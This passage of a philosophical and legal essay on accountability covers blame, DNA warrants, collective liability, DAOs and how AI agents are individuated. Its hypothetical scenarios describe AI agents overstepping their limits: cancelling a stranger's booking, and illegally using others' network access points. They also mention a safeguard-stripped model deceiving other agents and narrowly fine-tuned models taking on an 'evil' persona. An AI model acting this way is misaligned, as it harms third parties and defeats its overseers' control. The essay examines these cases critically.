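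One reply is that communication is the central form of blame, and the other forms derive from it. Fricker, in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), starts from a simple exchange in which I wrong you and you let me know, with feeling, that I am at fault. The point is to make me feel remorse, and so to bring my understanding of what I did closer to yours. Fricker does not look for conditions that every case of blame must meet because, on this view, the cases have only finding fault with someone in common, which explains little about why people blame.

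Suppose you hear that French lorry drivers may strike over pay. You blame the management, while a friend blames the union leaders. Neither of you is upset, and you don't expect anyone in France to hear you. Fricker argues that your blame still shares some features with the central case. You are making an accusation that the drivers could make for themselves, and you are trying to bring your friend's moral understanding closer to yours. If you keep your opinion to yourself, perhaps because you fear the response or think that speaking up would do no good, you are withholding something you could have communicated, as people also withhold warnings and arguments.

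This is a good explanation of why someone might blame a colleague in silence. It fits the car's owner less well, because the owner would gladly tell the driver off but can't. A follower of Scanlon could also reverse the derivation. Since Fricker accepts that all blame involves finding fault, they could take that judgement as basic and treat telling the culprit as one of several things people may then do. Fricker's order has the advantage of explaining why people who blame in private often want to confront the culprit. But even if it is correct, it shows only that the owner's silent anger makes sense as blame, and the owner still has no answer from the driver.

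*Blaming the dead* (Jefferson, 2024) considers people whom no message can reach. In David Lodge's novel *Thinks…*, Helen discovers after her husband's death that he was repeatedly unfaithful, and she writes in her diary that she would divorce him if he were alive. In Bristol in June 2020, a crowd pulled down a statue of the seventeenth-century slave trader Edward Colston and pushed it into the harbour. Helen and the crowd both seem to be blaming someone who can never respond.

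McKenna, who treats blame as part of a conversation, regards blame of the dead as derivative. It is fitting to the extent that we would blame them if they were here to confront. Jefferson reports that McKenna can blame Hitler in this way but not Caesar, because he can imagine confronting only Hitler. Jefferson thinks this account describes Helen well. She wants Martin to recognise what he did to her, and although her blame is fitting, it cannot get her that recognition. Jefferson thinks this is part of what makes death tragic for those left behind.

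The account works less well for Colston, since the crowd hardly wanted to argue with him. Jefferson argues that here the blame was a message to the living. The murder of George Floyd, less than two weeks earlier, had drawn attention to racism, and people removed the statue to make clear where they stood. Few people feel the need to protest Aristotle's defence of slavery, because nobody today suffers from the after-effects of slavery in ancient Greece. Jefferson had earlier suggested that blaming the dead deters living people who care about their posthumous reputations. The later article no longer treats deterrence as the purpose of blaming the dead, partly because it is hard to predict what future generations will condemn, and partly because the crowd was not trying to deter anyone from slave trading.

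If blame is mainly a signal to bystanders, it can matter less whether the person blamed is guilty. Jefferson accepts this in *Why We Blame the Dead* (Blog of the APA, 2026), saying that when students condemn David Hume's racism, his personal culpability is not really the issue and he becomes a symbol. That may be tolerable for a philosopher who died in 1776, but it would be much worse in the car park, where an owner could show the neighbours that careless driving is unacceptable by publicly shaming the wrong driver.

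Whether the dead are still blameworthy is a separate question. Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, argues that they can be, and that this is hard to explain on several existing theories. Those theories tie blameworthiness to features of a living person, such as a flawed character or the guilt the person deserves to feel. Fazeli ties it to deserving harm, and holds that people can be harmed after death because some of their interests outlast them. On this view, a dead wrongdoer can remain blameworthy and gradually become less so as they suffer the harm they deserve. But deserving harm is different from owing an answer, and it would be strange to say that Martin is still failing to explain himself to Helen.

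The untraced driver's case is easier for the address theories to handle than Martin's. The owner could pin up a notice in the car park addressed to whoever scraped the car, and the driver might see it and ring the owner. The notice would also tell other drivers what the owner thinks of such behaviour, but it would still be addressed to the culprit.

### Charging John Doe

American courts have had to decide how precisely a legal document must describe a suspect whose name is unknown. Prosecutors usually have to begin a case within a fixed number of years, and in some states a valid arrest warrant is enough to begin one. But the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the person to be arrested "particularly". When the police have an attacker's DNA but no name, prosecutors have sometimes sought a warrant for a "John Doe" described by his genetic profile.

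In August 1994, a stranger raped a woman in her home in Sacramento County, and prosecutors had six years to act. Four days before the deadline, they filed a complaint against "John Doe, unknown male", with a DNA profile covering thirteen locations on the genome. A judge issued a warrant the next day. The warrant listed the chance of a random match as 1 in 650 quadrillion among African Americans, and lower still in the two other groups it included. About three weeks after the deadline, the police arrested Paul Robinson, whose profile in the state's database matched.

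In *People v. Robinson* (2010), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that the prosecution had begun in time. The majority distinguished describing a suspect from notifying him. The description protects other people from mistaken arrest and ensures that the state has begun a case against a specific person, not "against nobody in particular". The suspect receives notice when the police carry out the warrant, which can be after the deadline. For accountability, this means the state can settle who has to answer before it can call on him to do so.

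Wisconsin's Court of Appeals had approved such a warrant in *State v. Dabney* in 2003, and the highest court of Massachusetts approved a DNA indictment in *Commonwealth v. Dixon* in 2010. According to the Suffolk County District Attorney's *High Court Okays Use of "John Doe" DNA Indictments*, prosecutors in *Dixon* had charged an unknown man with two 1991 rapes days before a fifteen-year limit expired. The court described the accused as "a singular and ascertained, but simply unnamed individual". It reasoned that defendants routinely receive notice after an indictment, so prosecutors may add a name later too (quoted in JURIST's *Massachusetts high court authorizes DNA warrants for unknown suspects*, 2010).

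Like "the boy who broke my window," "the man who raped her" refers to exactly one person. It would be useless in a warrant, because an officer cannot check whether it fits the man in front of him. Investigators can check a DNA profile against anyone. The profile serves as R in the analysis of anonymity because it gives them a second description that they can connect with the crime. Physical descriptions often fail because they fit too many people. A California court had rejected a warrant for a white man in his early thirties with dark hair and a medium build, which could have described many men in Oakland.

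A genetic description can also fail. In *State v. Belt* (2008), the Kansas Supreme Court accepted DNA warrants in principle but rejected the warrants in that case because they listed only locations on the genome that all humans share. The Connecticut Supreme Court's *State of Connecticut v. Terrance Police* (2022) concerned a 2012 crime in which a man robbed and shot a woman in a supermarket car park. The police recovered a sweatshirt and a revolver nearby, both with traces of several people's DNA. Shortly before the five-year limit for prosecution, they obtained a John Doe warrant based on this mixed DNA and a general physical description. A tip led them to the defendant in 2018. New tests found the DNA mixtures on several of the items at least 100 billion times more likely if he was one of the contributors than if all the contributors were unknown people.

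The court nevertheless overturned his conviction and ordered the charges dismissed. When the judge signed the warrant, nobody knew whether the mixtures contained the attacker's DNA, and the warrant did not say how rare the profiles were. Later tests could not make up for the fact that the description did not identify a particular person at the time. The court agreed that a unique profile from a single source would normally be enough.

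Justice Moreno, dissenting in *Robinson*, thought that even a unique profile was not enough. He called the warrant a "clever artifice" to beat the deadline, because it did not authorise anyone's arrest. The police systems for wanted persons could not accept a DNA profile, and nobody had assigned an officer to carry out the warrant. The majority replied that a warrant that names someone also requires outside information, since the police have to connect the name with a physical person.

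Both sides have a point. The profile described Robinson exactly, but until the database search it did not reveal who he was. The search identified him in 2000 only because the authorities had taken his blood the year before, wrongly believing that his record required it. Without that mistake, the warrant would have described him just as accurately but would not have helped the police find him.

### Payment without an answer

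Victims of untraced drivers can sometimes get compensation even though nobody can make the driver answer for the accident. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by a levy on motor insurers, compensates people injured by untraced drivers. It generally doesn't pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless the accident also caused a significant injury, so the owner of the scraped car would get nothing.

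Suppose instead that a hit-and-run driver breaks a cyclist's leg. The Bureau may compensate the cyclist with money that comes indirectly from other motorists' premiums. Neither the Bureau nor those motorists caused the injury, and they have nothing to explain. A John Doe warrant, by contrast, pays the victim nothing but allows the state to call on the attacker to answer if the police ever find him.

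The driver owes the cyclist an answer from the moment of the collision, even if nobody ever asks for one. Compensation can cover lost wages, but without an answer the cyclist can only guess whether the driver was looking at a phone or had a seizure at the wheel. The cyclist would probably resent the driver in the first case and pity them in the second, but a driver with a good excuse never gets to offer it. While the driver is unknown, no one can judge whether they should still be on the road, and suspicion may fall on an innocent neighbour with a dented bumper.

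Time makes this worse. The Connecticut Supreme Court explains that time limits on prosecution exist partly because the basic facts of a case become obscure and people lose the means to defend themselves. Delay also makes an action harder to explain. A driver who comes forward after thirty years may be willing to tell the cyclist what happened but no longer remember it.

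## What if many people acted and none can be singled out?

A hit-and-run driver is one person whom nobody has found. Large organisations often create the opposite problem, in which everyone involved is known but no single person seems to have done the thing that went wrong. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980, as Braham and van Hees (2009) recount in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*.

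Thompson was writing about government officials. When a policy does harm, people tend to blame either the official at the top or the whole department. The top official may never have heard of the decision, and blaming everyone treats the clerk who objected like the manager who pushed it through. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) extends the problem to oil spills and bank failures. He argues that so many people contribute in so many ways that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible.

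In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing, work she and her colleagues revisit in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). She found many hands at four levels. No one in a software company makes every decision about a program. Separate teams write its parts, often reusing other people's code. The program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may be faulty. Machine learning adds the people who define the task, choose the data, pick the version that scores best and monitor it in use. Many of them start from a model that another company trained, which also involved many people. If a hiring tool is unfair to women, the bias may have entered with the data and grown at a later step.

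Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can address. If they are right, better records would help trace most of these actions. It is harder to know what to do when no one can be singled out even with complete records.

### When a group can give its own reasons

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can sometimes answer for itself, partly because its decision can differ from its members' opinions. Take the events company whose AI agent cancelled a stranger's wedding reservation. Suppose its three directors had earlier considered whether to let agents act on other companies' websites without asking a person first. They agreed to allow it only if the agents were reliable and the websites had safeguards, and they voted on each condition separately.

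| | Are the agents reliable? | Do the websites have safeguards? | Should the agents act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions passed, so the company let its agents act alone, although two of its three directors thought it shouldn't. If the bride asks why, the company can truthfully answer that it judged its agents reliable and the websites safe, even though neither Ben nor Chloe believed both. If Ana leaves, nobody at the company will believe both, but the company can still use its minutes to give this answer, and it can change the policy.

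List and Pettit argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can form a judgement about that choice and has enough control to act on its judgement. A company with a board, records and a spokesperson can meet these conditions, but a crowd of strangers usually can't.

Pettit also describes cases in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Braham and van Hees call this a "problem of no hands" and think such conclusions are too hasty. The case of the three directors gives their doubt some support. The bride can ask Ben what evidence he had that the agents were reliable, and ask Chloe why she trusted the websites. Their answers would have some substance, though they would not replace the company's.

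According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, almost everyone who writes on the subject accepts collective responsibility as the sum of what the members contributed, but they disagree about whether it can be anything more. The company can explain its permissions to the bride whichever side is right.

### Two hunters and one pellet

People who cause harm together often have no formal organization or record of their decisions. In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and a man called Simonson. He asked them to be careful, and they could see him on the slope above them. A quail flew up between them and Summers, and both men fired in his direction from 75 yards away. One pellet hit him in the lip and another hit him in the eye, which caused most of the damage. The pellet in his eye could have come from only one gun,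 but nobody could establish which.

An injured person normally has to prove that a particular defendant caused the injury. Under that rule, the plaintiff in *Summers v. Tice* (1948) would have lost against both hunters, although at least one of them had certainly shot him. The Supreme Court of California instead reversed the burden of proof. Both hunters had been negligent, so each had "to absolve himself if he can". Since neither could, each was liable for the whole damage. If it came to $10,000, Summers could collect all of it from either Tice or Simonson and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

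The court drew on an earlier case, *Ybarra v. Spangard*, in which a patient was injured while unconscious on an operating table. He couldn't know what had happened, but the doctors and nurses might, so that court expected them to explain. Reversing the burden in such a case gives people who know something a reason to talk.

Van Hees, in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*, looks for mechanisms that would lead people to reveal the culprits when gathering evidence is too expensive. D. J. Levinson has argued for sanctioning every member of a group so that they will identify the guilty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* finds this even more troubling than the US Navy's practice of cancelling a whole crew's shore leave, which it says harms morale and mostly fails.

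Summers's case differs from the Navy's because both hunters had done something wrong. It also differs from the operating theatre case because neither hunter necessarily knew whose pellet had hit Summers. The same court later acknowledged that nothing in the case showed the hunters to be better placed than Summers to find out. Holding both hunters liable compensated Summers without establishing which of them had shot him in the eye.

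### Two hundred drug companies

The court's later case involved far more possible culprits. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Sindell developed a bladder tumour and a precancerous condition. She alleged that the manufacturers should have known DES could cause cancer, and that they had neither tested it properly nor warned anyone. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and a generation later Sindell could not establish whose product her mother had taken.

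The rule for the hunters did not fit. Everyone who could have shot Summers was in court, but the appeal in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved only five companies, and perhaps none of them had made the pills Sindell's mother took. The majority therefore looked at the companies' share of sales rather than their number. Sindell claimed that Eli Lilly and five or six others had produced 90 per cent of the DES on the market. If so, there was a 90 per cent chance that one of them had supplied her mother. The court held that a plaintiff who sues the makers of a "substantial" share of the drug can recover from each in proportion to its sales, unless that company proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

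Suppose that DES injured 100 women, each of whom suffered $1 million of harm, and that the injuries followed sales exactly.

| Company | Share of sales | Women its pills injured | Payment to each woman | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | $500,000 | $50 million |
| B | 30% | 30 | $300,000 | $30 million |
| C | 10% | 10 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Companies that no longer exist | 10% | 10 | $0 | $0 |

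Company A pays $25 million to the 50 women it injured and $25 million to 50 women it did not injure. Its total is still $50 million, which is the harm its pills did. The majority quoted a similar calculation for a company with a fifth of the market, and accepted that in practice a company's payments would only approximately match the harm it caused.

Each woman in the example receives $900,000 of her $1 million loss. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court considered making the companies jointly liable, as the hunters had been. Company C might then have to pay a woman the full $1 million, although there was only one chance in ten that its pills had injured her. The plaintiff also suggested inflating every share until the total reached 100 per cent, which would raise A's payment to about $556,000, B's to $333,000 and C's to $111,000. The court rejected both ideas because it wanted each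 company to pay only for the harm its own product had done, so each woman bears the remaining $100,000 herself.

### Paying for the harm or for the risk

Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that a company could now be liable when it was "much more likely than not" that it had played no part in the injury. That is Company C's position in all 100 cases. In Richardson's view, tort law had always required a match between a defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's injury. The law review comment *Market Share Liability Adopted to Overcome Defendant Identification Requirement in DES Litigation* treats the change as an exception to the rule that a plaintiff must identify the defendant, while another comment, *California Expands Tort Liability Under the Novel "Market Share" Theory*, says that the court removed the burden of identification "and thus the causation requirement".

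The first description seems to fit the companies better across all their cases. Company C injured ten women, and its $10 million matches the harm it did. If DES had been just as risky but by luck had injured nobody, C would owe nothing. The hunters would also have owed Summers nothing for his eye if both had missed. So neither rule makes people pay merely for creating a risk. But the second description is more accurate in any one woman's case, because she has shown only that C might have injured her.

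This affects what she can ask C. She can demand to know why C sold the drug without proper tests, and C can answer, because it did sell the drug. She can't usefully ask why C injured her. In *Brown*, the court refused to let women who relied on market shares sue for fraud as well, partly because fraud depends on what a particular manufacturer knew, which can't be divided according to sales the way damages can.

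The defendants in these cases are therefore accountable in the ordinary way for their own carelessness, the hunters for firing towards a man they could see and the companies for what they failed to test or disclose. Holding them liable for the injury itself distributes its cost without establishing who caused it.

### A summons in a chat box

Unlike the hunters and the drug companies, Ooki DAO had no postal address, only a website. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members govern it by voting online with digital tokens, often without managers or an office. In September 2022, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives trading in the United States, sued Ooki DAO. Shearman's *CFTC Delivers Notice to Ooki via Chat Box* explains that the CFTC accused it of running an unregistered trading business. The founders of the business had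 already agreed to pay $250,000 for their part in it.

The CFTC needed a defendant that a court would recognise, so it sued Ooki DAO as "an unincorporated association" (*Plaintiff's Consolidated Opposition to Amicus Curiae Motions for Reconsideration*, 2022). According to the law firm Seward & Kissel, the CFTC argued that everyone who had voted with the tokens was a member and had unlimited liability.

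The CFTC also had to deliver the lawsuit to someone. On 22 September, it submitted the papers through the help chat box on Ooki DAO's website and posted a notice in the organisation's online forum. In an order dated 3 October, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this and treated Ooki DAO as served from 22 September. Willkie's *CFTC Brings First of Its Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023) reports that four outside parties then objected, mainly arguing that this denied the token holders due process. The CFTC replied that the organisation had in fact received notice. The judge stood by the decision on 20 December, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022). Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, and it lost by default in June 2023.

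In the John Doe warrants, a DNA profile described exactly one man but gave the police no way to reach him. The Ooki DAO case was almost the reverse, because the chat box and the forum could reach people connected with the DAO without establishing who they were. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* observed that it was still unclear whether the founders, the DAO or its voters were responsible.

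A court can therefore decide that something counts as an organisation's address, even if the organisation never chose to have one, but it can't ensure that someone will be there to answer. Ooki DAO's chat box sent automated replies, which are not an explanation. But the token holders could make decisions together and could presumably have voted to hire a lawyer, so Ooki DAO was more like the driver who has gone abroad than like a dissolved company.

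### A theorem about shares of responsibility

In some groups, it might be impossible to divide up responsibility even if every member is identified and every message is recorded. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (April 2026) set out to prove this for certain combinations of people and AI agents. They call the result the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem.

They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among the members of a group, including its AI agents. An acceptable division has to satisfy four axioms:

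1. **Attributability.** A member has a share only if its action made a difference to how likely the outcome was.
2. **Foreseeability Bound.** A member's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given that member's action and what it knew when it acted.
3. **Non-Vacuity.** At least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to exactly 1.

The theorem also requires an autonomy score for each AI agent, which is the product of two numbers. The first, between 0 and 1, represents how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The second represents how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's.

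Finally, the group must contain a feedback loop that includes both people and AI agents. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, and a doctor reviews the recommended treatment and sends updates back to the diagnostic model. If officials review what AI systems produce but send nothing back, there is no loop and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the systems are.

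Let *n* be the number of members in the smallest such loop, and *a* the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in these loops. No division satisfies all four axioms if

*a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on what happens inside the loop. By Attributability, only its *n* members can have a share in them.
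2. Each member would have to predict agents that act on information it doesn't have. According to a lemma, no member can therefore give such an outcome a probability above 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can be larger than that either.
3. The shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to come to 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1.

Non-Vacuity plays no part in this contradiction.

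Suppose a manager at the events company sets discounts, a pricing agent turns them into prices, and a booking agent sells dates at those prices. The manager then adjusts the discounts in response to the bookings. One Saturday, the company finds that it has sold the same hall to two couples. The pricing agent scores 0.9 for acting without approval and 0.8 for independent beliefs, so its autonomy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The booking agent scores 0.9 on both, so its autonomy is 0.81. The lower autonomy score sets the limit on each member's share of the responsibility, which is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The three shares therefore total at most 0.84, leaving at least 0.16 that belongs to nobody. The manager, the only human in the loop, can bear no more than 0.28.

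Better logs would not change these figures. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and oversight boards cannot close the gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

They tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, each with five people, five AI agents, and random autonomy scores and connections. Every group above the threshold had a shortfall and no group below it did. This was bound to happen, because they calculated the shortfall as 1 − *n*(1 − *a*), which is positive exactly when *a* is above the threshold. They describe the simulations as a check on the model's internal consistency and say testing it on real systems would require measuring the autonomy of agents in use.

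### Do the shares have to add up?

The impossibility disappears without Completeness. If the minimum share is no higher than 0.28, the manager and the two agents could each take 0.28 and satisfy the other three axioms. Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider a weaker requirement, that the shares add up to at least some number γ below 1, which raises the threshold to 1 − γ/*n*. If the company has to allocate only 80 per cent of the responsibility, the threshold for a loop of three rises to about 0.73, and the pricing agent's 0.72 no longer reaches it. As they point out, the impossibility returns at a higher level of autonomy. But how much must be allocated is a moral or legal choice, as they also acknowledge.

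They defend full allocation partly by saying that the law has consistently rejected anything less. *Brown* is a counterexample, since the Supreme Court of California knowingly left the women unable to recover the share of damages attributed to companies they could not sue.

They also cite joint liability in support, but it violates Completeness in the other direction. Tice and Simonson were each liable for all of Summers's damages, so their shares add up to 2. The theorem cannot represent this, because it defines responsibility as a single whole that the members divide.

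*Who Is Responsible* makes a similar argument in ethics about people who stone a victim to death together. Each thrower relies on the others much as a gunman relies on the mechanism of a gun, and a gunman is no less responsible because the mechanism helped cause the death. So every thrower, on this argument, is fully responsible for the killing, even if there are a million of them. On the rival view, which *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) calls the dilution principle, a person's responsibility shrinks in proportion to their causal contribution. Completeness doesn't require exactly that principle, but it does require that one member's share leave less for the others.

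The Foreseeability Bound faces a more serious objection. Suppose each hunter could tell that his shot had one chance in a hundred of hitting Summers in the eye. The axiom then limits each hunter's share to 0.01, and 98 per cent of the responsibility belongs to nobody, though the case has no AI agents and no feedback loop. This seems wrong. We hold people responsible for careless accidents because they could foresee the danger, even when the accident was unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, and the hunters' add up to only 0.02.

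The lemma also has a gap. Members may know little about an agent's choices, but it doesn't follow that they must give the outcome a low probability. Suppose the booking agent's choice between two halls is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The other members can reasonably give each hall a probability of one half. Under the lemma, that figure would have to approach zero as the agent's autonomy approached 1. If all three members' limits were one half, they would add up to 1.5, and there would be no shortfall.

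The final step of the proof is still sound, because the shares cannot add up to 1 if each has a low enough limit. But the theorem does not show that autonomous agents in feedback loops create such limits, or that an acceptable division of responsibility needs them.

It also divides responsibility only among the individual members of the loop, so it cannot assign any to the company that set the loop up. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their impossibility result would "dissolve entirely" if Attributability required only that the group as a whole had contributed to the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions instead. List and Pettit's account gives a reason to do so when the group can make and explain its own decisions. The couples who booked the same hall can ask the manager about the discounts and the company why it let two agents sell dates with so little supervision.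 The company owes them a full explanation no matter how much the manager has already told them.

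## Which entity acts when an AI agent acts?

When AI agents act, it can be unclear how to list the actors involved. Tibebu and Shemtaga start from a list of members when they divide responsibility in a group. The two hunters who shot at Charles Summers were easy to list because each had one body and one continuous life, so a court could summon the same men who had fired three years earlier.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty of identifying which entity acts with a story set in 2030. The Claude app on your phone offers to speed up your home internet, and you tap "Yes". The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult an analysis service built on another company's model, GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap, open-source Qwen agents probes your router and surveys nearby access points. Alexa, which runs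 your home automation, coordinates with them and reports twenty minutes later that it can improve the connection by 60 per cent.

Three months later, two FBI agents knock on your door. Your home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's, which is a federal crime. You ask Claude to investigate. It reports that the Qwens consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service with its own AI agents, and passed data to the Claudes and GPTs, which worked out new configurations together. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes. Nobody claims that agent, and the Qwens stopped running months ago. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains and leave the question to the reader.

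### No body and no single life

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a company may process one message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while a single chip works on several conversations at once. Finding the hardware would therefore not help much in identifying which entity acted.

An AI agent may exist only for the few minutes a task takes, or it may run for years while its operator replaces the model, rewrites the instructions and clears the memory, until nothing of the original remains. An operator can also copy only the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, or the weights and the instructions, or both along with the whole conversation so far. Two agents can therefore be the same in some of these respects but not in others.

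### Four candidates

The actor could be the model, meaning the weights and the design that uses them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers rejects the view that people are talking to the model. Beckmann and Butlin report two of his reasons, which are that a model doesn't change during a conversation and that it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires.

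An instance, which has its own context, fits both points better. Chalmers prefers to identify the actor with the conversation thread, even if the company switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch creates a new instance, and that the instance matters more than the thread.

Another possibility is that the actor is the persona, the character that a model adopts. Developers train models to behave as a particular assistant, but the character can shift. When researchers trained models narrowly on writing insecure code, some of them took on a broadly "evil" persona in unrelated conversations. A persona can belong to one instance of a model or recur across many.

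The actor could also be the whole system, including the tools, instructions and any helper agents. The count in the home-network story depends heavily on which candidate is right.

| Candidate | AI actors in the story | What a correction would change |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At least 3: Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen | The weights, for everyone who uses that model |
| Instance | At least 25 | One run, which may already be over |
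| Persona shared across instances | About 5, if each product has one character | That character, wherever the model adopts it |
| Whole system | 1, or 3 if the GPT-7 service and MeshBoost are separate | Permissions, tools and instructions |

The figure of 25 includes eighteen Claudes, Alexa, and at least two each of the GPTs, the Qwens and MeshBoost's agents. If build 3847.20b is none of these, there are 26. The story doesn't specify what Alexa and MeshBoost run on, so the number of models is also uncertain. Arbel and colleagues mention that today's Alexa uses a custom version of Claude. If Amazon used Claude without changing its weights, Alexa and the eighteen Claudes would be one actor counting by model but two counting by persona.

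The choice also affects whom to blame and what to fix. If the booking helper cancelled a stranger's wedding reservation because the model tends to exploit any cancellation button it finds, the developer should retrain the model, although this will affect customers whose agents never cancelled anything. If the cause was that the events company's instructions put too much weight on securing the date, the company can rewrite them and stop its helpers from cancelling other people's bookings. Deleting the instance would achieve little, since it has already shut down and another one with the same weights and instructions would probably do the same.

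The instance is still the best source of an explanation. Jonathan Birch argues that no lasting individual takes part in a conversation with a chatbot, because only the transcript and the weights connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that steps are also connected through information the model stores as it processes text. For each token, a word or part of a word, the model computes and stores "keys", which index information, and "values", which contain it. At later tokens, it forms "queries" and matches them against the keys to retrieve the relevant values. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links to earlier tokens.

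These links carry much more information than the visible words, but the same model can recompute the stored values from a complete transcript because they depend on the weights and the text. An events company that kept the weights and the transcript could restart the booking helper roughly where it stopped and question it. A different model would have to interpret the transcript as a record of another model's work.

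### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs to identify AI agents in two ways. Thin identity links an agent's action to a human principal, much as banks must link transactions to known customers. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with its own coherent goals.

Even thin identity can be hard to establish. In one version of the story, a single person has removed the safeguards from an instance of GPT-7 and told it to take over home networks through "optimisation" services. It starts fifteen Qwens, which lead an innocent Claude into a trap. The records show a Claude authorising the route, so an investigator relying on them might blame you or Claude's developer, Anthropic. This kind of deception is easy because starting another instance takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity.

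Thick identity is mainly about deterrence. Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Suppose Betty can steal $1,000, and the theft is certain to bring a $5,000 fine. The fine would deter Betty if she had to pay it, but Anna pays, so Betty gains $1,000 by stealing no matter how large the fine is.

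Now suppose that each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's thefts and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. To deter these twins, the court would have to treat them as one agent and punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must use goals to decide what counts as one AI agent. If the eighteen Claudes all want the same thing, deleting one leaves seventeen to pursue it. If each cares only about its own task, punishing the wrong one won't deter the one that acted, just as fining Anna wouldn't deter Betty if Betty cared only about herself.

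This is a good argument about which agents to sanction, but an agent that shares a goal with the wrongdoer may know nothing about the wrong. If Anna was at home while her twin Betty robbed a shop, punishing both might work as a deterrent, but Anna still couldn't explain why Betty chose that shop. Eighteen Claudes with one goal could be a single target for deterrence even if only one of them has a record of why it authorised the route.

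### A person who becomes two

Philosophers have long asked what makes someone the same person who acted earlier. David Shoemaker's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) traces the link between this question and responsibility to John Locke. Locke called "person" a forensic term, "appropriating actions and their merit", so the concept exists partly to settle who answers for what. On the usual reading, Locke thought that you are the same person as whoever had the experiences you remember, even if you now have a different body or soul. On this view, punishing you for something you could not remember would be no different from creating you miserable.

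Locke's view suits AI agents in that it doesn't depend on hardware, but memory is a poor test of who acted. Someone too drunk to remember a crime may still have committed it. And if surgeons copied your memory of a theft into my brain, I would not become accountable for the theft. Copying memories is ordinary with AI agents. An operator can paste the booking helper's records into the context of a new agent, which may then describe the cancellation as its own.

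Later theories added intentions, beliefs and character to memory, and required an unbroken chain of such connections. Derek Parfit tested these theories with a case of division. Suppose each half of your brain could support your whole mental life, and a surgeon transplants one half into each of your two brothers, whose brains no longer work. Both wake up with your memories, intentions and character. They can't both be you, because they are two people and you are one, and there is no reason to choose either over the other. Parfit concludes that you don't survive, but that this is nothing like ordinary death, since almost everything you care about in survival continues in both brothers.

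Shoemaker applies this to a bank robber who divides into Y and Z. Both remember the getaway with pleasure and intend to spend the money. If only the person who committed the robbery can be responsible for it, and neither Y nor Z is that person, then the robber has escaped responsibility by dividing, which seems wrong.

Some philosophers avoid the result by holding that Y and Z both existed from the start and shared one body until the division. On this view, whether one or two people robbed the bank depends on whether the surgeon later divides the robber. The alternative is to stop requiring that the person responsible be identical to the person who acted. Responsibility would then require only that the action be the person's own, and more than one later person could own the same action.

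What makes a past action someone's own is less clear. A chain of psychological connections may not be enough, because a brain tumour could gradually give a man an entirely different character without breaking the chain. Nor does every break in the chain remove ownership. If an injury changes much of a woman's psychology but leaves the part of her character that led her to act, the action may still be hers. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains an agent cannot assume either that the agent still owns its earlier actions or that nobody does.

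### Do both copies owe an answer?

Suppose the events company copies the booking helper, with its full context, just after the cancellation, and assigns one copy to the catering and the other to the flowers. If AI agents can owe answers at all, both copies owe one for the cancellation, because both come from the agent that cancelled and have equal access to its reasons. If the catering copy then orders food in someone else's name, the flower copy doesn't owe an answer for that order. The helpers that searched for halls and compared prices don't owe one for the cancellation, since they were already separate agents when it happened.

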